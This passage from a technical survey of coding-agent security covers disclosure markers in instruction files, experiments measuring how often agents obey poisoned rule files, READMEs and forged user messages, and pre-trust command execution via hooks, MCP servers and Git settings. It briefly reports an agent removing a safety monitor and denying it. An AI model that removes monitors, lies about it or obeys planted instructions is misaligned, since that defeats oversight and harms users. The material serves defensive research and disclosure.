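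The four questions have different answers for the two markers. systemd's notice takes almost no work to add, is openly addressed to the contributor and shows up in the list of changed files. It surprises the user before they submit, when the surprise is useful, unless they have told the agent to open the pull request itself. NetworkManager's word is just as easy to add, but it can damage someone's reputation and the user has no reason to expect it. An agent could reasonably include the word and say so in its final answer, as OpenAI advises for uncertain directives. The marker would then catch only people who read neither the submission nor the agent's summary, who are the people the maintainers want to catch.

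If the user tells the agent to leave the word out, the user's instruction takes priority, but the project's terms still apply. systemd, for example, requires disclosure of AI help either way, and an agent that denied its part in the work would be deceiving the maintainers. The agent can leave the word out and disclose the help plainly.

Both markers work as filters only if the agent and the contributor comply. A contributor can delete the word or the notice without reading the code, and an agent that never loads AGENTS.md leaves neither marker. Claude Code did not load the file by default until six days after Churchill's article, and then only in projects without a CLAUDE.md. Churchill's broader point is that the markers, like hostile instruction files, work because whoever writes the file steers the agent.

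### Whether judgement can serve as a security boundary

All of this relies on the model's judgment, and many security engineers would object that a security boundary can't depend on it. alokrm (2026) makes this objection in *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions*, arguing that the application should decide what a task permits before the model reads any outside text, then check each proposed action against that record. For example, a support assistant that summarizes a ticket has no permission to send email. If text in the ticket leads the model to try, the permission check blocks the attempt regardless of how the model interpreted the ticket.

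The objection has some force against the four questions, because the model answers them by reading text that an attacker may have written, and the attacker can supply a plausible purpose along with the directive. OpenAI warns developers that, without clear formatting, it can be extremely difficult for a model to tell malicious text from the developer's instructions. It also concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the update the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. How often agents obey hostile instruction files has to be measured, but a ranking of authority that exists only in training doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave in a particular session.

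People usually reply that no fixed rule can separate useful directives from harmful ones. Commands are too common in instruction files to be a warning sign, and `npm test` looks the same in a legitimate project and a malicious one. alokrm's ticket assistant is an easy case because it has only one permitted output, a summary in the support agent's view. A coding agent may need to install packages, start servers and run programs it has just written, and nobody can list all those actions in advance for a request as short as "fix the login bug".

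Asking the user about everything doesn't solve the problem either. In its guidance on scope, OpenAI warns that confirming trivial actions could train users to approve every request automatically.

The reply is right about the text of directives but weaker about their effects. A program can't determine whether a sentence in CLAUDE.md was written in good faith, but it can block any command from reading the user's cloud credentials or contacting an unknown server, whatever the model concludes. Where possible, it is therefore better to limit the harm from a malicious directive through technical controls than to rely on the model to recognise it. The model can then use its judgement for choices such as whether to follow a naming convention, add a test or mention an odd word in a commit message, where the user can see and undo a mistake.

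## Tests of whether agents obey hostile instruction files

Researchers have measured how often hostile content in a repository gets an agent to act against its user, with results ranging from 0% to more than 90%. The results vary partly because models differ, and partly because researchers put the content in different places and counted different outcomes as successes. Only some experiments used instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Others planted text in a README or another tool result, or hid malicious code in files the agent was likely to run, so their results apply less directly to instruction files.

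### Poisoned coding rules in Cursor and Copilot

In September 2025, *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported an early large test. It used models that were current that May, so its rates don't describe today's agents. The researchers took five rule files from a popular public collection, paired each with a real project and inserted one malicious instruction per test. They wrote 314 such instructions, covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They removed openly hostile wording, so the agent saw a neutral technical description of the action.

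Both editors ran commands without asking for approval. Each test ran once, for up to three minutes, and began with the same request to refactor the code according to the rules. When Cursor chose the model automatically, the attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. On one project the researchers also compared specific models.

| Editor | Model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
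| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini did worse than Claude in Cursor and better in Copilot, so the program around the model affected the results too.

The researchers used a generous measure of success, counting an attack if a fifth of the expected command's parts appeared in what the agent ran, or if even one part matched that wasn't routine setup. They checked 339 results by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action. If that share held for the worst project, its success rate would fall from 84.1% to about 75%. Attempts to gather information about the machine succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for attempts to send data out.

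In a smaller test with 20 of the attacks, the wording of the user's request made little difference, with 15 to 19 attacks succeeding for each of five requests. The wording of the planted text mattered far more. Across five ways of presenting the same actions, the number of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0 to 19.

### How the user's request changes the risk

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, studied the user's side in more detail. In an August 2026 experiment, they hid malicious code in configuration or test files, rather than poisoning instruction files, and measured whether an agent ran it during an ordinary task. They counted an attack as successful only if a planted secret reached a server they controlled, a much stricter test than matching parts of a command.

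The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, again without approvals. It used 20 real repositories in four programming languages, with two ways of hiding the code in each. The researchers combined these with four tasks, four styles of request and three sets of skills and rules. They also recorded how often the agent warned the user.

| Task | Attack success | Agent warned the user |
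|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and run the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The attack succeeded over five times as often when the user asked for the tests as when the user asked for a bug fix, though the malicious code was in a test file for both tasks. The researchers attribute this to bug fixes involving more selective reading and editing, which makes the agent less likely to execute the poisoned file. Installation is harder to compare because its malicious code was in a configuration file, and agents may be more cautious with those. In runs without skills or rules, even when the agent read the poisoned file, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time for tests and 26.4% for installation.

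Zhu and colleagues based the styles of request on 1,296 prompts collected from screenshots that developers had posted on X and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. They removed very short or long prompts, near-duplicates and text in other languages, which left 635. A language model scored these on 12 features, such as directness and vagueness, and a clustering program sorted them into 15 styles. The experiment used a plain baseline and three of the styles: chatty and vague, terse and incomplete, and vague with typing errors.

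Attack success was 25.8% for the baseline, 21.1% for chatty requests, 20.5% for terse ones and 26.5% for requests with errors. Only the terse style differed significantly from the baseline after the researchers controlled for task and skills. That result is weak evidence because they had picked the three styles after seeing them stand out in preliminary runs on part of the same benchmark. They also give incompatible explanations for it, suggesting in one place that terse requests make the agent explore more and in another that they make it do less. Their worked example supports the second explanation, since the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the malicious code. Terse requests also had the lowest task completion rate, which makes them a poor defense.

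The third variable was the text that users supply to guide the agent. The researchers gathered 480 skills and 480 rule files from GitHub. Attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time with no such text, 25.5% with ordinary skills, and 22.3% with skills plus explicit security rules. The security rules raised the rate of warnings from 10.5% to 14.8%, but the agent often gave the warning after the malicious code had run.

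Without skills or rules, the attack succeeded less often against two other agents, in 7.7% of runs for OpenCode, an open-source agent, with the same GPT-5.4, and in 6.6% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 in Codex was no safer than GPT-5.4, at 23.0%. Claude Code's low rate may be misleading, because the results record no completed task in any of its 610 usable runs. Either the agent was doing less of the work or the check for completed tasks failed.

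### Conflicts between the user and a README

A model can run poisoned code without misjudging whose instructions count. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested that judgement directly in *IH-Benchmark*. They wrote 2,323 scenarios in which instructions from two sources conflict, plus 365 controls without a conflict, and ran each scenario five times on each of 32 model configurations. The conflicts involve either a user challenging the system prompt or a tool result containing an instruction the user never gave. The coding scenarios put this instruction in a repository's README, which the model had to read for its task.

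On average, models kept to the system prompt in 84.6% of the first group and to the user's request in 69.6% of the second. Doing well on one group didn't guarantee doing well on the other. A reasoning version of Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on the first and 61.2% on the second. In the second group, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, GPT-5.4 scored 97.2% and Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%. Models that resisted the planted instruction usually still completed the user's task. In a sample of 10,000 such cases, 79% of the answers completed it fully and another 17% substantially.

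Models prevented unauthorized disclosure about 80% of the time and unauthorized tool actions about 78%, but ignored planted instructions to change the format of their answers only half the time. McCauley and colleagues made most of the planted instructions harmless in themselves, to separate obedience to the right source from general caution about harm. A model that follows a planted instruction to add a disclaimer might still refuse to leak a password.

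A warning about tool results in the system prompt helped, though not for every model. Average compliance was 63.4% without a warning and 76.2% with a detailed one. Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both started at about 31%, but Grok rose to 88.9% and Nova only to 35.2%.

These scores can't be applied to AGENTS.md, because the benchmark assumes that a README has no authority over the user's task and that ignoring its instructions is always correct. An instruction file has some delegated authority, and a model that ignored every line would fail its user. *OctoBench* (2026) is closer to this problem, with 32 coding tasks in which requirements from two of three sources conflict: the user's request, the system prompt, and an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file. *Harness-IF* (2026) can move the same rule from one source to another, which helps separate the effect of a rule's content from that of where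 it appears.

### Text that poses as the user

A model can rank its sources correctly and still misidentify which one it is reading. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (October 2026), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues tested models on tool results containing text that imitated a message from the user. They first measured how often each model carried out a task when the real user requested it, then how often it did so when the forged message requested it. The first measurement is needed because a model may refuse the forged request without detecting the forgery, if it would also refuse that request from the real user.

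Each model received over a hundred pairs of tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment where agents handle things such as email and calendars. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks for the real user and 29.7% for the forged one, a difference within the margin of error. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 favored the real user more clearly, at 65.5% to 43.2%. In a second environment, where the forged requests were as ordinary as the real ones, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which the rate was 72.5%.

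The main tests let the attacker place any characters in a tool result. When the program neutralized some of those characters, the attack on Opus 5 failed with one output format but worked with another, and GPT-5.4 remained vulnerable with both. The attacks work because models infer who is speaking partly from writing style and from text that looks like a message boundary, even though they could rely on the real boundaries alone. Training a smaller model to resist one of these false cues gave it little or no protection against the other.

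Edelman and colleagues propose a detector that reads the model's internal activity and flags any part of a tool result that the model is treating as the user's words. In their tests, it separated forged from clean text almost perfectly. But it would not help much with instruction files, which they did not test. Codex and Claude Code already send these files in a user message, so a hostile line in one does not have to be disguised as the user's words.

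The programs also present these files to the model as instructions to obey. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code introduces CLAUDE.md with a statement that its instructions override default behavior and that the model must follow them exactly. Codex labels the text of AGENTS.md as instructions. Agents that often obey these files are therefore partly doing what their developers intended.

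### Results on newer models

In November 2026, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* replayed 43 real injections from GitHub against five models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Four never carried out a planted instruction. The other, a small and fast model, did so in about a fifth of cases, mostly when acting as an agent that sorts incoming issues. Projects are likely to choose a small, fast model for an agent that runs on every new issue, so this result is relevant to real use.

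Each model gave one response per attack and worked with simulated tools. Sonnet returned no answer in 16 of the 43 runs and Opus in 22. An empty answer protects the user from the attack, but it leaves the task undone and doesn't show what the model would have done on a second attempt.

Developers also commission tests. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan replayed 85 sessions of coding and personal agents with an automated attacker. The attacker was trained on many strategies to approximate a skilled person, and it placed text only where an outsider could plausibly have put it. The report warns against comparing models on this test, because the attacker had trained against Claude models and replaying one model's session on another can produce odd behavior.

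### Why the rates differ

| Study | Hostile content | Agent or model | What counted as success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Text in rule files | Cursor and Copilot, 2025 models | Agent ran a command partly matching the target | 41.1% to 84.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Code in configuration and test files | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Secret reached a test server | 8.6% to 45.5% by task |
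| McCauley and colleagues | Text in tool results, including READMEs | 32 model configurations | Model failed to keep to the user's request | 30.4% on average |
| Edelman and colleagues | Tool results posing as the user | Six models in AgentDojo | Model completed the planted task | 22.0% to 61.7% |
| *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* | Real injections from GitHub | Five models from 2026 | Model carried out the instruction | 0% for four, about 20% for one |

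The measured rate of compromise depends on how compromise is judged, even for the same runs. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, a language model judged 19.6% of runs as compromised, while a fixed automatic check found 15.4%. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the agent merely showed that it intended to run the malicious command, which would produce a higher rate than requiring stolen data to arrive. A measure based on commands can also miss attacks that work without the agent running anything suspicious. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes one in which a poisoned rule file leads the agent to write code that uses the attacker's package in place of a legitimate one.

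Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both let agents run commands without approval, which made thousands of automated tests possible. Their figures therefore estimate what happens when nothing checks a command before it runs. In ordinary use, a person who reads each approval prompt would block some of these attacks, as would the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, but neither study measured how many.

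The plausibility of a planted instruction may matter most when comparing newer models. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) planted three kinds of text in the same 10 AgentDojo tasks and ran each four times. No model followed AgentDojo's standard attack, which openly claims to speak for the user. Every model acted most often on an instruction that seemed to come from someone else involved in the user's affairs. A model can score perfectly against a well-known attack and still follow a request that fits its surroundings. Instruction files are full of such requests, and an attacker can write a malicious one in the same tone as the honest lines around it.

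### What a low rate means over many sessions

An agent may meet the same hostile file many times, so even a 1% success rate per session can make an eventual successful attack likely. If each session independently has a chance *p* of ending in a successful attack, the chance of at least one success in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 sessions at 1%, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per session | 10 sessions | 100 sessions | 1,000 sessions |
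|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

The table covers only sessions in which the agent loads hostile content, so a year of work in a clean repository adds none. A team of 50 people who each start 20 sessions in a poisoned repository reaches 1,000.

By the same arithmetic, a perfect score does not prove that a model never fails. A model with a true failure rate of 6.7% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 43 independent attacks without a failure. Opus 5.5 answered only 21 of the 43, so a true failure rate of about 13% would give it the same chance of a perfect score.

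Independence is a strong assumption, because repeated sessions often share the same file, model and kind of request. In the extreme case, 1% of hostile files would work every time and the rest never would. A team that encountered a single hostile file would then face a 1% risk however many sessions it ran, instead of the 63% that the formula gives for 100 sessions. The real risk probably falls between these extremes, since models vary from run to run but tend to react similarly to the same text. The risk is higher if an attacker can revise the file after a failure, because the attack's success rate then rises from one session to the next.

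## Configuration that runs commands when a project is opened

Unlike a hostile instruction file, which works only if the model follows it, project settings take effect without the model. Some can start a command before the user types a request. At that stage the user's main protection is the trust prompt, which can't prevent anything the program does before the prompt appears.

### What happens at startup

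A command-line agent does several jobs after a developer starts it in a folder and before it accepts a request. The order varies between products and versions. The table lists the jobs in an unsafe order to show what can go wrong.

| Step | Purpose | What a repository can influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read settings | Combine the user's preferences with the project's | Which programs later steps start, and where the agent sends its requests |
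| 2. Collect Git information | Give the model the current branch, changed files and recent commits | Which helper programs Git runs |
| 3. Start MCP servers | Make extra tools available | The command that starts a local server |
| 4. Run start hooks | Prepare the session | The command itself |
| 5. Ask for trust | Let the user refuse an unfamiliar folder | Nothing, if the program is sound |
| 6. Wait for the first prompt | Begin the user's task | Nothing further |

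In this order, Git, the MCP servers and the hooks have all run by the time the user can answer no, and each could have executed a command that the repository's author chose. Asking for trust earlier solves most of the problem. The program still has to check the user's own records before asking, to find out whether they have already trusted the folder. It can also read the project's settings beforehand, as long as it doesn't act on them until the user has answered.

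According to *Before the First Prompt* (2026), a guide to Codex's startup, Codex now ignores the project's configuration in an untrusted folder, loads no hooks and starts no MCP servers. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) describes how Codex 0.23.0 and earlier automatically loaded a project's settings and ran the commands in its MCP definitions as soon as the user started Codex in that project, without asking for confirmation.

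Claude Code had a trust prompt in all the cases below, but researchers repeatedly found steps that ran before it, or that did more after approval than the user had reason to expect.

### Check Point's three findings in Claude Code

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws in how Claude Code handled project files that arrive with an ordinary clone. Donenfeld and Vanunu work for the security company Check Point and published their findings on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all three flaws.

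For the earliest finding, Donenfeld and Vanunu gave a test project a start hook that opened the calculator, a harmless stand-in for hostile code. When they started Claude Code, they read in the trust prompt that it might execute files "with your permission". Claude Code normally asked before running a shell command, so they expected a second prompt before the hook ran. Instead, the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the trust prompt. Nothing in the session showed that a command from the repository had run.

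The prompt appeared before the hooks ran, but it did not explain everything the user was agreeing to. Check Point reported the flaw on 21 July 2025. Anthropic's fix, completed on 26 August, strengthened the warning in the prompt but still allowed hooks to run after the user agreed.

The improved warning also mentioned commands in a project's MCP definitions, so Donenfeld and Vanunu looked for a way to start a server without the user's consent. They found that a project's settings file could mark the project's own servers as approved. Teams use this to spare colleagues the setup, but it also let strangers approve the servers in their own repositories, which only the user should be able to do. This time the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt, before the researchers could answer it.

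They reported this flaw, CVE-2025-59536, on 3 September 2025. Anthropic fixed it on 22 September by making MCP servers wait for the user's approval regardless of the repository's settings. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists 1.0.111 as the fixed version.

The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-21852, involved the setting that can redirect Claude Code's requests to another address. Claude Code applied this setting and sent several requests before the user had answered the trust prompt. The requests included file names and recent commit messages, and each carried the user's API key, the secret that identifies an account and allows Anthropic to bill it. Whoever controlled the new address could read the key.

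This attack could do harm beyond the victim's computer, although it started no process there. Teams can keep shared files in an Anthropic workspace, and every workspace key gives access to them. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that someone who stole a key could read and delete colleagues' files, fill the team's storage and run up charges.

Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025. Claude Code now makes no network requests until the user accepts the trust prompt. Check Point's Donenfeld and Vanunu date the fix to 28 December, but users may have had it somewhat earlier, because NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists 2.0.65 as the fixed version and a later version, 2.0.71, was apparently available by 16 December.

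Some later accounts merge the hooks and MCP findings. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) puts both under CVE-2025-59536 and describes the hook as running before the trust prompt, whereas in Check Point's test it ran after the user had agreed. The same paper points out that the specification for agent skills doesn't prescribe how an agent should decide to trust its configuration. Each developer therefore has to find this kind of flaw in its own product, but can fix it without waiting for a new standard.

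### What Sonar found running before the prompt

Check Point tested particular features. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry, who works at Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, started instead with what Claude Code did before the trust prompt, using logs of the files it opened and the commands it ran.

Two kinds of project setting ran commands too early. One names a script that supplies the user's API key, and Claude Code ran that script on startup. The other defines a hook. Check Point's start hook needed the user's approval to run, but Nizry reports that an attacker could configure a hook to run before the approval prompt. Project settings overrode the user's global settings, so careful global settings did not protect the user.

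The logs also showed Claude Code running `git status`, which lists changed files, before it asked the user to trust the folder. When this command runs, Git reads settings stored in the folder, and one of them can name a program for Git to run. Anthropic removed the early `git status` in version 2.0.34, but when Nizry examined version 2.0.50, Claude Code was still running five other Git commands before the prompt. Several of Git's more obvious command-running settings had no effect on these commands because of how Claude Code called Git, but Nizry eventually found a combination that worked.

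Anthropic fixed the remaining Git problem and both settings problems in version 2.0.71, and Nizry says all the fixes were in place by 16 December 2025. The first attempt had addressed only one command, but the underlying fault was that Claude Code ran Git at all in a folder the user hadn't yet accepted.

Claude Code had already had a similar problem with Yarn, a JavaScript package manager that can load plugins from the project folder. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* records that versions of Claude Code before 1.0.39 could trigger these plugins before the trust prompt on machines with Yarn 3.0 or above. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59828* (2025) describes a related flaw from September 2025, in which checking Yarn's version number was enough to run a project's code. With both Yarn and Git, the agent's developers had to know how a separate program would respond to files in its working folder.

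### Git settings that come with a folder

Git keeps a repository's local settings in a configuration file inside a hidden folder called `.git`. An ordinary clone creates a new configuration file on the receiving machine instead of copying the original. Cloning a hostile project from GitHub or updating it later therefore doesn't bring in its author's Git settings.

Copying the whole folder does. A zip archive, shared drive, synchronized folder or USB stick can preserve `.git` exactly as the sender prepared it.

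Git's maintainers have warned about this for years. Git's documentation describes cloning an untrusted repository as generally safe, but running Git commands inside a `.git` folder from an untrusted source as unsafe. Jeff King, a Git developer, gave the same answer in January 2020 to someone who asked about passing archived repositories around a team. The documentation also excludes a repository's local settings from what it calls protected configuration, because an attacker can control them fairly easily.

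The risk grows when a program runs Git automatically. A developer who unpacks an archive and only reads the files hasn't run Git. But code editors display the current branch and mark changed files, so opening the folder in one may run Git in the background. Sonar demonstrated attacks of this kind against three editors:

- Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, which fixed the flaw (CVE-2021-43891) in version 1.63.1
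- the JetBrains family of editors, which fixed it (CVE-2022-24346) in version 2021.3.1
- GitHub's Atom, which never did

Visual Studio Code's solution was to run no Git operations until the user trusts the folder. After hearing from Sonar, Git's maintainers concluded that Git would always have potentially dangerous features that an attacker could reach this way. The programs that call Git therefore have to determine when it is safe to do so.

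Fixing a program doesn't fix its extensions. After Microsoft repaired the built-in Git support in Visual Studio Code, Sonar found that GitLens, an extension with 27 million installs, still ran Git commands in untrusted folders. The original attack worked against GitLens without changes (CVE-2023-46944).

### Eight flaws in seven agents

Coding agents run Git on startup for much the same reason as editors, and many have had the same flaw. On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight such flaws in seven command-line agents under the name GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that four were still unpatched at publication, and that Manifold had seen the pattern in other agents it did not name.

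In each case a repository's Git configuration named a command, and the agent caused Git to run it. The command ran with the user's access, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. The sandbox didn't block it because the sandbox restricts commands that the model requests, and the agent's own program had started Git. A well-behaved model couldn't have prevented this either, because no model was involved.

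The tools ran the command at different points. Claude Code and Hermes Agent ran it before the user accepted the trust prompt. Alibaba's Qwen Code ran it before the user logged in, and xAI's Grok Build ran it on the first keystroke. Goose, an open-source agent, ran it only after the user started a code review, but before contacting its model.

paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, a developer's blog post, compares how the companies responded. Goose's maintainers acknowledged the report and fixed the flaw in version 1.44.0. Their entry in a public database of open-source flaws, OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026), gives it a severity of 7.0 out of 10. Cursor also released a fix, though paddo found no advisory for it. Alibaba accepted the report on Qwen Code but hadn't patched it. xAI closed Manifold's report as a duplicate of one it had earlier classed as informative, a label for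 reports that a company doesn't consider security problems. Manifold contacted the Hermes team six times through five channels without getting an assessment.

Five of Manifold's reports came back as duplicates, so other people had found the same flaws independently, which makes it more likely that attackers could have found them too. The danger is still limited because an attacker has to deliver a complete folder, not just a hostile link to a GitHub project, and because the code runs with the user's permissions rather than an administrator's. But a developer's permissions usually include access to source code and stored passwords.

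### OpenAI's three CVEs

OpenAI published three CVEs for Codex on the same day as Manifold's disclosure and credited three unrelated research groups. Each CVE involves a different Git setting, and none can be exploited through an ordinary clone.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's record, covers the setting that also affected most of the agents in GitSpawn. The setting names a helper program that lets Git find changed files faster. Both the command-line and desktop versions of Codex ran the helper while collecting information about the repository. OpenAI fixed the command-line version in 0.131.0.

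The other two affected only Codex Desktop. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) concerns Git's hooks, which run at fixed points in Git's work and are separate from an agent's hooks. A repository's configuration could direct Git to an attacker's hooks, which Codex's automatic Git operations then ran. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) concerns filters, programs that convert files as Git processes them. Codex inspected a folder as soon as the user opened it, without a trust prompt, and Git could run a filter chosen by the attacker. OpenAI fixed all three flaws in version 26.519.22136 of the desktop application for macOS and 26.519.21041 for Windows.

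The severity scores exaggerate the differences between these flaws. The filter flaw is rated 9.8 out of 10 and the other two 7.3, partly because the higher score is based on an attack over a network that needs no action by the user. But according to OpenAI's description, the user must open a prepared folder. Zero Day Initiative, which received the finding through its hacking contest, says the same in its advisory, *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026). An administrator deciding what to patch first therefore has little reason to treat the two 7.3 flaws as much less urgent.

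### How the flaw returned in Claude Code

Anthropic had stopped the early `git status` in version 2.0.34, released on 5 November 2025. Manifold found the same startup behavior in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026. Manifold reported the flaw the next day, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of another received that day. Version 2.1.196 contained a fix.

On 15 July, Manifold reported another route through Claude Code's paid cloud review command. It used a different Git setting, which Manifold hasn't named publicly, and again took effect before the trust prompt. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket. The route still worked in version 2.1.252 when Manifold retested it on 1 September.

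paddo blames the recurrence on the method of repair. In this reading, the 2026 fix leaves Git running early but removes dangerous settings from each Git command that Claude Code issues. Every new feature that calls Git then needs the same treatment, and the cloud review command, which Anthropic added in version 2.1.111, lacked it for at least one setting. Visual Studio Code's approach of waiting for trust would cover every Git setting at once, including ones that nobody has yet identified as dangerous.

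A test by paddo on version 2.1.259 gives this some support. In a folder the user had never trusted, Claude Code no longer triggered the file-monitor setting, although running Git directly did. The test used a non-interactive session, and Anthropic states that Claude Code skips trust verification in those. Something other than the trust prompt must therefore have stopped the command, most likely the removal of the setting. The test didn't cover the cloud review.

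Waiting for trust, however, doesn't protect sessions that show no trust prompt, and once a user says yes, the hostile Git setting takes effect. Someone who trusts a colleague's archive probably means to trust the code and has never thought about its Git configuration. Removing dangerous settings helps in both situations, so using both methods works better than using either alone.

Users were unlikely to learn about any of this from Anthropic's release notes. paddo read the changelog entries for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 and every version since, and found no mention of Git or the trust prompt.

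### Cursor's setup command

In another case from the summer of 2026, the hostile file did arrive with an ordinary clone. Cursor's command-line agent can work in a separate copy of the project, called a worktree, so its edits don't affect the developer's files. A new worktree has no installed packages or build output, so Cursor runs a setup step first. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* that this step ran a command from a file in the repository before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

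It also ran the command outside the sandbox, even if the user had turned the sandbox on. Developers who chose the worktree feature to keep the agent away from their files, and also used the sandbox, had neither protection during setup.

Manifold reported the flaw on 20 July 2026. On 23 July, Cursor released a build that moved the setup command behind the trust prompt. On 29 July, it closed the report as informative and published no advisory. According to Manifold, Cursor's reasons were that an attack requires the user to clone or open a hostile repository and that the report hadn't demonstrated a way around workspace trust.

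Neither reason is persuasive. The product is meant for opening repositories, and Manifold pointed out that the same condition applied to CVE-2025-64109, a flaw in which a file from the same folder started an attacker's MCP server. Cursor had accepted that flaw as a vulnerability and rated its severity 8.8. On workspace trust, Cursor's fix made the command wait for the trust prompt, which implies that it hadn't waited before.

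The label matters because Cursor's July changelog doesn't list the new build, so without an advisory, people on older builds may not learn that they need it. The fix is also incomplete. Manifold said that on current builds, the setup command still runs outside the sandbox once the user has trusted the folder. Users can avoid this by turning off worktree setup.

### Code that runs after trust but before the first prompt

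Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (3 August 2026) examined what can happen after the user gives approval but before they type a prompt, even when a program correctly waits for that approval before running anything from the repository.

Codex makes users review each command hook separately before it can run. Datadog found that a repository could run commands without a hook by configuring a local MCP server. Once the user trusted the project, Codex immediately started the local servers in the project's configuration, without waiting for the user to call a tool or the model to respond.

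Datadog used environment variables to make Claude Code run a program from the repository in place of Git. Environment variables are named values that a program passes to the processes it starts, and one of them lists the folders where the computer looks for programs. A project's settings can change that list, so Claude Code's background Git commands ran the repository's program. The repository needed no hook, MCP server or unusual Git setting.

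Codex and Claude Code apply a second check to different settings, so a user who assumes they work the same way would be wrong. Codex has a separate review for hooks but not for MCP servers. Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, but hooks need only the general trust approval.

Datadog notes that any program can attach its own meaning to environment variables, so a list of dangerous ones will always be incomplete. The list of Git settings that Claude Code has to remove has a similar problem. Datadog offers a search for common startup controls but warns that a clean result doesn't prove a project safe. It advises developers to treat trusting a project as equivalent to running its setup script.

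Whether this behavior counts as a flaw is a matter of policy. Rony Utevsky, of the security company Adversa AI, reported a related case to Anthropic, which declined it as outside its threat model. Anthropic holds that a user who trusts a folder consents to its whole configuration, so the boundary is working as designed when code runs afterwards. On that view, Datadog's Claude Code case needs no patch. The position is consistent with Anthropic's response to the hooks report in 2025, when it changed the warning and left the hooks running. But this is a lot to expect of users, who would have to recognize that an ordinary-looking list of folders can determine which program runs when Git is called.

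### Cases and patch status

The table gives the latest reported status. For Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build and Claude Code's cloud review, this comes from Manifold's tests on 1 September 2026.

| Case | Trigger | Position relative to the trust prompt | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Yarn plugins (CVE-2025-65099) | Starting the agent with Yarn 3.0 or above installed | Before | Fixed in 1.0.39 |
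| Claude Code: Yarn version check (CVE-2025-59828) | Starting the agent with Yarn installed | Before | Fixed by September 2025 |
| Claude Code: start hooks | Accepting the trust prompt | After, with no clear warning | Stronger warning since August 2025 |
| Claude Code: self-approved MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536) | Starting the agent | Before | Fixed in 1.0.111 |
| Claude Code: changed request address (CVE-2026-21852) | Starting the agent | Before | Fixed in 2.0.65 |
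| Claude Code: API key script and hooks (Sonar) | Starting the agent | Before | Fixed in 2.0.71 |
| Claude Code: background Git commands | Starting the agent | Before | Fixed in 2.0.71; returned by 2.1.193; fixed again in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code: cloud review | Starting a review | Before | Unpatched in 2.1.252 |
| Codex: MCP definitions (CVE-2025-61260) | Starting the agent | No confirmation required | Affects 0.23.0 and earlier |
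| Codex: Git file monitor (CVE-2026-19592) | Opening or using the repository | No approval prompt | Fixed in 0.131.0 and in Desktop |
| Codex Desktop: Git hooks (CVE-2026-19590) | Automatic Git operations | No approval prompt | Fixed |
| Codex Desktop: Git filters (CVE-2026-19593) | Opening the folder | No trust prompt | Fixed |
| goose: Git file monitor (CVE-2026-72718) | Starting a review | No trust prompt | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
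| Hermes Agent: Git settings | Starting the agent | Before | Unpatched in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code: Git settings | Starting the agent | Before the user logs in | Unpatched in 0.22.3 |
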